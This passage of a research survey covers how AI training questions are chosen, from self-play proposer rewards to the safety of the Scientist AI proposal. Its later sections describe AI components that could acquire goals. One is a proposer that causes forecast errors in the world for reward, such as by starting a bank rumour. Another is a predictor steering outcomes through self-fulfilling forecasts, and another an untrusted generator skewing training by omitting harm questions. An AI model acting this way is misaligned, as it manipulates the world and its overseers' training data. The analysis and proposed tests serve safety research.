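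Kim and colleagues first tested this on artificial grids. High-reward cells, the peaks, lie behind walls of low reward, and a moderately rewarding area in the middle can trap the search. On a two-dimensional grid with 2,601 peaks, the student found 734 by itself, 2,165 with the best form of replay and 2,453 with the teacher. On a four-dimensional grid with 1,296 peaks, it found 17, 120 and 247. The teacher helped proportionally more on this harder grid, but the student still missed about four-fifths of the peaks, and the average distance between its samples and the target barely changed.

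The results were better on two continuous problems, one with 25 separate clusters and one with many peaks in 32 dimensions. The table shows KL(p||q) over whole sequences of steps, in nats, calculated from the bounds that Kim and colleagues report. This score heavily penalizes missing peaks.

| Source of training samples | 25 clusters | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | 18.3 | 263.2 |
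| Student and replay of large errors | 1.8 | 45.7 |
| Student, replay and teacher | 0.1 | 1.1 |

In four tasks involving molecules, DNA and RNA, the student also found more of the best candidates with the teacher than without it. However, this method requires training a second network, and in a very large space the teacher may still miss many of the student's errors.

Each of these experiments has a single fixed target. In the lawn example, this means the teacher chooses which causes to consider for one wet lawn, but not which lawns to ask about. A teacher for an inference network would have to choose both.

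### Rewards for middling difficulty

A language model that solves mathematics problems has no known R(z) to compare its answers with, so designers usually measure a question's difficulty by the model's success rate. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) explains why questions the model always or never solves are useless for reinforcement learning. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average of all attempts at the same question, so if every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, there are no differences to learn from.

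For a success rate p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which Foster and colleagues call learnability. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. They show that, under some assumptions, the expected improvement from one update can't exceed a quantity proportional to learnability. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on choosing among categories of problems, also finds that 50% is the best target, but it uses the average size of the differences between outcomes and their mean instead of the variance.

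To test their idea, Foster and colleagues sampled at least four times as many questions as they needed, had the model attempt each one eight times and trained it on those with the highest learnability. Across five combinations of training method and dataset, this selection method reached the ordinary method's best test score in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. Final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher. All the questions came from existing datasets, so the results support selecting questions of middling difficulty but don't show that a model can write good ones.

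Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, use the same variance to reward a proposer:

reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v = p(1 − p)

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried R-Zero's rule with the solver's success rate, p, in place of the agreement among its answers, so the reward is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. The table compares the rewards for a question according to how many of eight attempts the solver gets right.

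| Correct attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Chae and colleagues | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The evidence conflicts on which rule works best. Liu and colleagues compared four rules within SPICE, using Qwen3 4B. Average benchmark scores were 40.7 with Absolute Zero's rule, 41.4 with an equal reward for every question that was neither impossible nor trivial, 43.6 with R-Zero's rule and 44.9 with their own. But when Chae and colleagues replaced the rule in Absolute Zero with one that targets 50%, final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

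The reliability of the answers might explain the difference. Python checks the answers in Absolute Zero, so a question the solver rarely gets right is probably just hard. In SPICE, a low success rate could also mean that the question is unclear or its official answer is wrong, and Absolute Zero's rule would reward such questions highly. Neither group tested this explanation, and both worked with small models.

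### Repetitive and convoluted questions

These rewards seem to prevent trivial questions, although the proposers failed in other ways. Chae and colleagues took 800 questions from different stages of Absolute Zero's training and found that the later ones were harder. R-Zero's questions also became harder as its labels got worse.

One was repetition. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge whether R-Zero's new questions were equivalent to earlier ones. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over training. R-Zero's penalty for similar questions covers only one batch, so the proposer can return to old questions in a later round. The penalty also compares wording, so a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits looks different from one about the wheels of vehicles, although the same equations solve both.

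Li and colleagues penalised the proposer for questions that resembled any earlier question. To compare solution methods instead of wording, they had a model translate each question into a short program and measured how similar the programs were. They also mixed old questions into the solver's training. The share of duplicates then fell from 59% to 53%. With Qwen3 4B, the average mathematics score rose throughout five rounds, to 52.6. R-Zero's score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and then fell to 42.9, close to the model's starting score. Without the penalty for repeating earlier rounds, the new system reached only 49.6.

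Self-made questions can also become needlessly complex. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, the proposer writes variants of theorems that the solver hasn't yet proved, and a third model, the guide, rewards it for relevance and clarity. When Luke Bailey and his colleagues removed the guide's reward, so that only the solver's success rate counted, the proposer began to write long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". The share of such statements rose from under 10% in the original theorems to over 80%, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long.

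Without the guide, the solver had more solvable problems to train on but proved fewer of the target theorems. Extrapolation suggests that it would eventually prove 65.5% of them, compared with 67.1% with the guide. This difference is small, since the estimates vary by about 1.1 points. When the proposer had no guide and no longer saw the unproved theorems, training on its problems worked no better than training on the targets alone. A proposer that never trained did help, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems it wrote.

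Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network of related statements. They prove that if the network is well connected, a proposer that moves through it at random is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. They also propose a measure of diversity to discourage artificial complexity. In practice, it is difficult to make a language model explore the network widely, because it tends strongly towards certain kinds of statements.

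Those habits matter more when no program can check the answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that proposers then favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare but demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. Without a reliable success rate, the proposer also has little evidence of whether a task is too easy or too hard.

### Questions from documents

SPICE gets the variety in its questions from outside the model. A program picks a passage at random from a collection of 20,000 documents. The proposer reads it and writes a question whose answer is in the passage, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. Given a passage about the solar system, an early version of the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter. A later version asked how far away a star must be for an alien planet's moon to cover it exactly in an eclipse.

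To measure the proposer's and solver's progress separately, Liu and colleagues gave a solver saved early in training questions from later proposers. Its success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the questions became harder. They also gave later solvers questions from an early proposer, and the success rate rose from 55% to 85%.

On Qwen3 4B, SPICE raised the average benchmark score from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero and 40.7 for Absolute Zero. When a much larger model wrote the questions without being trained itself, the score reached 43.0. In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. Documents provide answers as well as topics, so this gap doesn't measure the value of variety alone.

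Changing the documents provides better evidence about coverage, because the solver has reliable answers in every case.

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

The solver did best on the subject its questions came from. Switching from general documents to mathematical ones raised the mathematics score by nine points and lowered the other by seven. A collection of documents therefore has its own bias, but people can inspect and change the documents more easily than a proposer's tendencies.

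Documents can also make a proposer look better than it is. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) suggests that some of its proposer's hardest questions may be adapted from difficult problems already in the documents.

### Why easy questions can be useful

A preference for easier questions can sometimes help training. If a solver succeeds once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts at a question will all fail 99% of the time, leaving reinforcement learning with no success to reinforce. If easier exercises raise its success rate to 5%, about a third of these sets of eight attempts will contain at least one success.

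In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition problems that Llama 3.2 3B had failed in all of 128 attempts. One copy of the model, the teacher, wrote questions and answers without seeing the hard problems. Another copy, the student, trained on the teacher's questions and answers for ten steps. The teacher's reward was the resulting change in the student's accuracy on a sample of the hard problems.

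The exercises quadrupled the first-attempt success rate on MATH and doubled it on HARP, both collections of competition problems, even though most of the teacher's answers were wrong. A clear, well-formed question mattered more than a correct answer, which is consistent with the suspicion that wrong labels alone don't explain R-Zero's decline. Rewards based only on the difficulty of the new questions were less stable and tended to produce more repetition.

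*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for starting with easy questions, but the argument assumes that early stages are simpler and can tolerate larger errors, so they need fewer examples. Relevance to the target tasks also matters. *Learning on the Job* (2025) selects training tasks for their similarity to the target tasks. Matching difficulty to the model as well helped when the model was initially far too weak for most of the targets.

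Some hard questions may be useless for training because they contain errors. Bailey and his colleagues began with 5,000 theorems that software had translated into Lean. They removed those that GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove because of translation errors, which left 3,323. A system that concentrated on the theorems it couldn't prove would have spent much of its time on the ones they removed.

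A question can also have a high loss because its answer is uncertain, even when the network has nothing left to learn about it. Even a perfect network has an average loss of 0.62 nats when it predicts whether it rained before a morning with wet grass, compared with 0.12 for a morning with dry grass, because wet grass leaves more doubt. A selector that favoured high loss would therefore keep choosing wet mornings after the network had learned all it could about them. Kim and colleagues' teacher avoids this problem because δ falls to zero once the network matches the posterior.

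Success rates have no such safeguard. The success rate on a question about a coin toss stays at 50% however long the solver trains, and SPICE's rule gives that rate the highest reward. A solver that guesses among four options will typically be right twice in eight attempts, and the proposer then gets a reward of 0.82 for a question about a fact that the solver cannot work out.

### What measurements would settle the dispute

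Average benchmark scores can't show whether a system neglects rare questions. A better test would use a fixed set of questions from outside the system, with reliable answers, and deliberately include the rare classes. Researchers would report each class's share of training and its test loss. Classes with a small share might have high loss because they are inherently hard, so researchers would also have to raise one class's share while keeping total training constant. If its loss fell substantially, poor coverage was at least part of the cause.

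Difficulty needs to be measured separately for each question. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a predicted success rate of 50% may describe a mixture of very easy and very hard questions that the predictor can't tell apart. Repeated attempts at each question can distinguish these from questions the solver gets right half the time. If the true success rate is 50%, eight attempts will all have the same result less than 1% of the time, while a question that the solver always or never gets right will give the same result every time.

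The number of attempts also matters when comparing finished solvers. Chae and colleagues found that Absolute Zero's training improved results when the model had only a few attempts per problem, but the original model caught up when both had many. This suggests that training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To test whether better questions can do more, researchers could train identical solvers on equal numbers of valid problems from a trained proposer, an untrained proposer and a collection of documents. They could then give each solver hundreds of attempts at problems the original model never solved.

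## Whether a system can choose its questions without acquiring goals

Every remedy for poor coverage requires someone or something to decide which questions need more training. In the Scientist AI, this decision also affects safety, because the proposal depends on the Predictor, the network that estimates probabilities, having no preferences about what happens in the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training objective prevents it from having any, but how far that argument applies depends on which questions the Predictor trains on.

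### Why a unique answer leaves no room for preferences

Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, which requires having a choice. If two answers to a question scored equally well in training, a Predictor could give whichever one led to a preferred outcome, and training would never correct it. The objective J leaves no such choice because it is zero only when every answer equals the posterior. For example, the answer given wet grass is 0.69, regardless of how the gardener responds to it.

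Some forecasts still seem to leave a choice. Suppose a forecast of a grass-seed shortage makes people hoard seed, so that a published probability of 0.1 and one of 0.9 would each turn out to be right. The Predictor still has only one correct answer to "How likely is a shortage if the system publishes 0.9?", but something has to choose which number to publish. The proposal assigns this choice to the Scaffold, the code that calls the Predictor and decides what to release, and requires it to follow explicit, audited criteria. The choice between several self-consistent forecasts therefore moves to the Scaffold, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out, and people can inspect it there.

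### Requirement 5.17 and the questions nobody asks

Requirement 5.17 of the 2026 paper makes J an average loss over queries drawn from π, the training-query distribution, and places two conditions on π. First, harm-related queries must together make up at least a share τ_s of training, where Bengio and colleagues leave the value of τ_s to the designer. The Guardrail relies on these queries, and it withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm too much. Second, π must give equal weight to queries that differ only in which of two equivalent futures they concern.

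A minimum share for harm does not guarantee that the posterior is the only solution. Suppose π gives some query zero weight and no other part of the loss depends on its answer. Two Predictors that differ only on that query then have the same J, so both could reach J = 0. Uniqueness therefore requires every query to have some weight or to be tied to other queries by a consistency check. For example, training on "it rained" also determines the probability of "it did not rain" if the loss penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1.

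The query weights add up to 1, so at most 1,000 queries can have a weight of 0.1% or more, and in an infinite family all but a few must have tiny weights. If the vocabulary is finite, the limit on query length makes the family finite but still enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. Even if only one in a billion billion is a valid query, training can include almost none of the valid ones. The Predictor has to answer the rest by generalizing, and a low average loss guarantees little about queries with tiny weights.

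The minimum share protects harm queries as a class, but not each one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 replies in all. Suppose harm queries make up 1% of training, spread evenly over a trillion possible queries. If the Predictor has a loss of 5 nats on those 10,000 and zero on everything else, they add

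0.01 × (10,000 / 1,000,000,000,000) × 5 = 0.0000000005 nats

to J, which nobody would notice. A real network would probably make similar mistakes on similar queries, which would be easier to detect, but the minimum share doesn't guarantee this.

### Equivalent futures

The other condition on π concerns futures that are equally probable beforehand. Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide whether a gardener sprays the north lawn or the south lawn, and the two lawns are alike in every relevant way. Swapping "north" and "south" in every description of the future leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. The condition therefore requires training to include questions about the north lawn as often as the corresponding questions about the south lawn.

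Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier has a preference if its designers artificially give one class double weight. With a fair coin, counting each heads twice would move the learned probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.67. Asking twice as many questions about the north lawn is less serious, since the correct answers to those questions stay the same. But the Predictor may become more accurate about the north lawn and overlook more dangers on the south lawn, so the Guardrail would protect the two lawns unequally.

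The two conditions can also conflict. If a fair coin decides whether a factory releases a toxin, the release and its absence are equivalent futures in this technical sense, although only the release is harmful. Every question about the release then needs an equally weighted counterpart about its absence. If each question about harm had 99 such harmless counterparts, questions about harm could make up at most 1% of training.

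Such conflicts may be rare, because a counterpart must preserve everything the past implies and be short enough to be a query. But the protection against preferences depends on the same counterparts. Bengio and colleagues say that this protection grows with the number of counterparts the query language can express, and that they have not analysed how many there are. Having more of them would increase the protection but leave less room for questions about harm.

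### Consequence invariance

Consequence invariance is the requirement that training never favours a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Requirement 3.36, one of the paper's two versions, forbids the objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions from rewarding or selecting a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying it. Training can still penalize a wrong estimate of how a forecast will affect an election, but it can't reward a forecast for changing the result.

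Requirement 5.4 states this mathematically. Swapping equivalent futures throughout a Predictor's answers must not change the score the objective gives it, and each training update to the swapped Predictor must be as probable as the corresponding update to the original. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior treats equivalent futures alike. They also argue that an objective that rewards outcomes would violate both requirements, but they leave the exact relationship between the two for future work.

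Bengio and colleagues illustrate what invariance rules out with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Any probability of "up" between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes correct once it is published. A Predictor could therefore steer the number toward 5 by publishing 0.75 whenever it is below 5 and 0.25 whenever it is above. Invariance here means that swapping up and down makes no difference to the Predictor, so its probabilities of "up" at 2 and at −2 must add up to 1. The Predictor that steers toward 5 fails because it gives 0.75 at both, but one that steers toward 0 passes because it gives 0.25 at 2 and 0.75 at −2. Invariance therefore doesn't exclude every goal, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

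They also say that meeting Requirement 5.17 would automatically satisfy Requirement 5.4. An even π helps make the objective invariant, but it doesn't determine how a neural network updates. A network may represent "north" and "south" differently from the start and learn about one faster than the other, even if it gets equal numbers of questions about each.

### When a question-writer's reward depends on the world

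The simplest question-writer is a fixed rule, such as a program that draws statements from a grammar with probabilities set before training. It passes Requirement 3.36 because the Predictor's effects don't change the questions. It also meets the condition on equivalent futures if its probabilities are even. The rule reflects its designers' judgement of what is worth asking, but no part of the system learns to make that judgement.

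A proposer that earns reward when the Predictor makes errors, like the teacher network that Kim and colleagues trained, is an optimiser. Whether it can acquire goals about the world depends on how designers calculate its reward.

| Source of the reward | Ways to earn more | Can effects in the world raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Predictor's current error, checked against fixed data, proofs or program outputs | Find questions with larger errors | No |
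| The Predictor's improvement over later training steps on the same data | Find useful questions, or make the Predictor worse first | No |
| The Predictor's error on live forecasts | Find weak forecasts, or make events harder to predict | Yes |
| The next Predictor's success after new data collection | Find useful questions, or influence which data people collect | Yes |

With live forecasts, a proposer rewarded for forecast errors could gain by causing them. If it wrote "Will this bank fail next week?" and the published question started a rumour, the forecast might go wrong and the proposer would get more reward. Bengio rules out training the Predictor on the real-world effects of its outputs, including reinforcement learning on its real-world prediction errors. He also rules out training on anticipated effects, since a system could model how a biased answer would reduce its future errors.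 Because π is part of the objective, the same ban should apply to a component that sets π.

A fixed dataset closes these routes within one training run, because observations made after deployment can enter only the dataset for a later run. The case in the last row of the table becomes dangerous if the proposer carries over from one run to the next, or if developers keep whichever proposer led to the most successful product. Developers would then be selecting the proposer for its effects, even if its written reward did not include those effects.

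Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied how such incentives can arise by accident. For example, a recommendation system changes its users' interests and therefore its own future inputs. Meta-learning adds an outer process that adjusts how a system learns. In a toy version of the recommendation setting, systems with strong meta-learning improved their performance by changing the users. Meta-learning and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes failed simple tests for this behaviour but passed with a countermeasure. A proposer that earns reward for the Predictor's later improvement also adds an outer process, so it needs similar tests even if all its data are fixed.

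An error-seeking proposer also has trouble with the evenness condition. If the Predictor's error is 0.3 for the north lawn and 0.1 for the south, a proposer that asks in proportion to error will ask three times as often about the north. That breaks Requirement 5.17 as written. It is compatible with Requirement 5.4, however, because the proposer would favour the south lawn if the errors were the other way round. Designers could restore evenness by adding the counterpart of each question, where they know it. They could also reserve the harm share for a separate fixed rule:

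π = τ_s × (fixed rule for harm queries) + (1 − τ_s) × (learned proposer)

### Whether an untrusted generator can write the questions

LawZero addresses the danger of a goal-directed question-writer by requiring only the Predictor to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Predictor the estimator, say that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator assigns the right probabilities. They compare this to proof systems, in which a limited but reliable verifier can use a powerful prover's advice without trusting it.

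The comparison with a proof system works better for a finished estimator than for one in training. A proof system fixes the verifier's rules before the prover offers a proof, but the Scientist AI's estimator learns partly from what the generator proposes. The Explainer already influences which probabilities training adjusts, because it chooses the latent statements. A generator that also wrote the queries would have much more control over what the estimator is trained on.

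The generator could do damage without making any false statements. Suppose it writes questions about 999 harmless weedkillers and none about a toxic one. The estimator judges all 999 correctly. When a user later asks about the toxic product, the estimator may put the probability of harm at 0.1%, by analogy with the others, although the evidence in its dataset supports 20%. Checking the generator's statements would not reveal the problem, because the generator left out the toxic product.

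The omission would not matter if J reached zero and every query had some weight, but in any real training run it could. LawZero's argument therefore supports using an untrusted generator to produce arguments, but not giving it sole control of the training questions. The estimator also needs questions from a source the generator can't influence, varied enough to cover the weedkillers the generator leaves out.

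### The objection that science requires action

Critics of the proposal object that good science means actively seeking information. In the version of this objection that Bengio and colleagues discuss, an AI that only analysed existing data would fall behind one that ran experiments, asked targeted questions and adapted to what it found.

There is also a theoretical reason to run experiments. Suppose ants are common on brown patches of lawn. The ants may damage the grass, or they may prefer grass that is already brown, and a survey of any size could fit both explanations equally well. Removing the ants from a few patches would help show which explanation is right. If the two are equally probable, and removal works only if the ants do the damage, the Predictor will put the chance of success at 50%. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that their system would average over the two theories and have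 no drive to find out which is right.

Passive data are often more informative than in this example. Causes come before effects, so photographs taken over several weeks might answer the question, and the dataset can include other people's experiments. For the remaining cases, the proposal separates prediction from action. Bengio compares the Scientist AI to a theoretical scientist whose predictions others can use to plan experiments. The Scaffold can also search databases or run tools, and the results must go through contextualization before the Predictor uses them. If a learned component selects the tools, Bengio and colleagues want its success measured by improvement in J, not by its effects in the world.

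A planner could rank experiments by expected information gain, which is how much each should reduce uncertainty. A perfect test of the ants would gain log 2, or 0.69 nats, while one that identifies the right explanation 80% of the time would gain 0.19. The planner can calculate this from the Predictor's probabilities before anyone runs an experiment. But it still chooses actions for their predicted consequences, so its score must not become part of the Predictor's training.

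Seeking only information does not make the planner harmless. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) argues against a sharp separation between reinforcement learning and active inference (here, choosing actions to reduce uncertainty). Reinforcement learning can include rewards for information, and active inference can use reinforcement learning methods. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their Predictor may be an agent, and leave the safety of such systems to later work.

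This separation would slow research more in some fields than in others. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes research in which AI continuously reviews hypotheses while scientists choose the experiments. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, so a human decision before each one adds relatively little delay. In software research, where a test may take seconds, waiting for a person could eliminate most of the system's speed. Audited code could make the decisions faster, but much of the safety would depend on that code.

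### What the safety theorem assumes

For a specified harm, the theorem bounds the probability of training a dangerous Predictor by R × C. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short, but Bengio and colleagues have only informal arguments for the two premises that make the bound useful, namely that R is tiny for realistic harms and that C is small.

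*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, likewise calls the result a formal case based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The choice of questions affects both premises.

R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the chatbot example, if each of the 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. C should be small because training contains no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors.

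A gap in the training questions could produce many errors at once. If the Predictor never practised recognizing a certain kind of manipulation, it might miss that manipulation in all 10,000 replies. A 1% chance of such a gap could therefore mean up to a 1% chance of the whole pattern of errors. If a generator with its own goals created the gap deliberately, its choice of questions would provide the kind of signal that the argument for a small C excludes. The paper places the deliberate selection of harmful training data outside its scope, and the deliberate selection of questions raises much the same problem.

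### Tests that would bear on the question

Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors from different random starting points, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. They also suggest checking whether properties available to the training process, such as the size of gradients, indicate which Predictors in a group are dangerous. If so, C could be large. Researchers could run both tests with a fixed rule for choosing questions and again with a learned proposer, to see whether the proposer makes dangerous Predictors more common.

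A test for equivalent futures would use a simulated world with two interchangeable lawns. Researchers would train many Predictors, swap the lawns' names and train again. If errors consistently followed one name, something in the training process would be favouring that name, even if π were perfectly balanced.

Researchers could test for hidden incentives by adapting Krueger and colleagues' tests. A proposer could earn reward either by finding real errors or by changing the simulated world so that forecasts failed. It should leave the world unchanged when its reward comes only from fixed data. Running the test over several rounds of data collection would show whether the incentive returns when the same proposer is kept from one round to the next.

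Testing the untrusted-generator argument requires a more adversarial experiment. Researchers would train a generator to make the Predictor underestimate one particular harm solely through its choice of questions, with all the answers kept correct. They would then gradually replace its questions with ones from an independent fixed rule. An untrusted generator could safely write most of the questions if replacing a small share restored accurate harm estimates. But if the underestimate persisted until the rule wrote nearly all of them, the generator would have to be as trustworthy as the Predictor.
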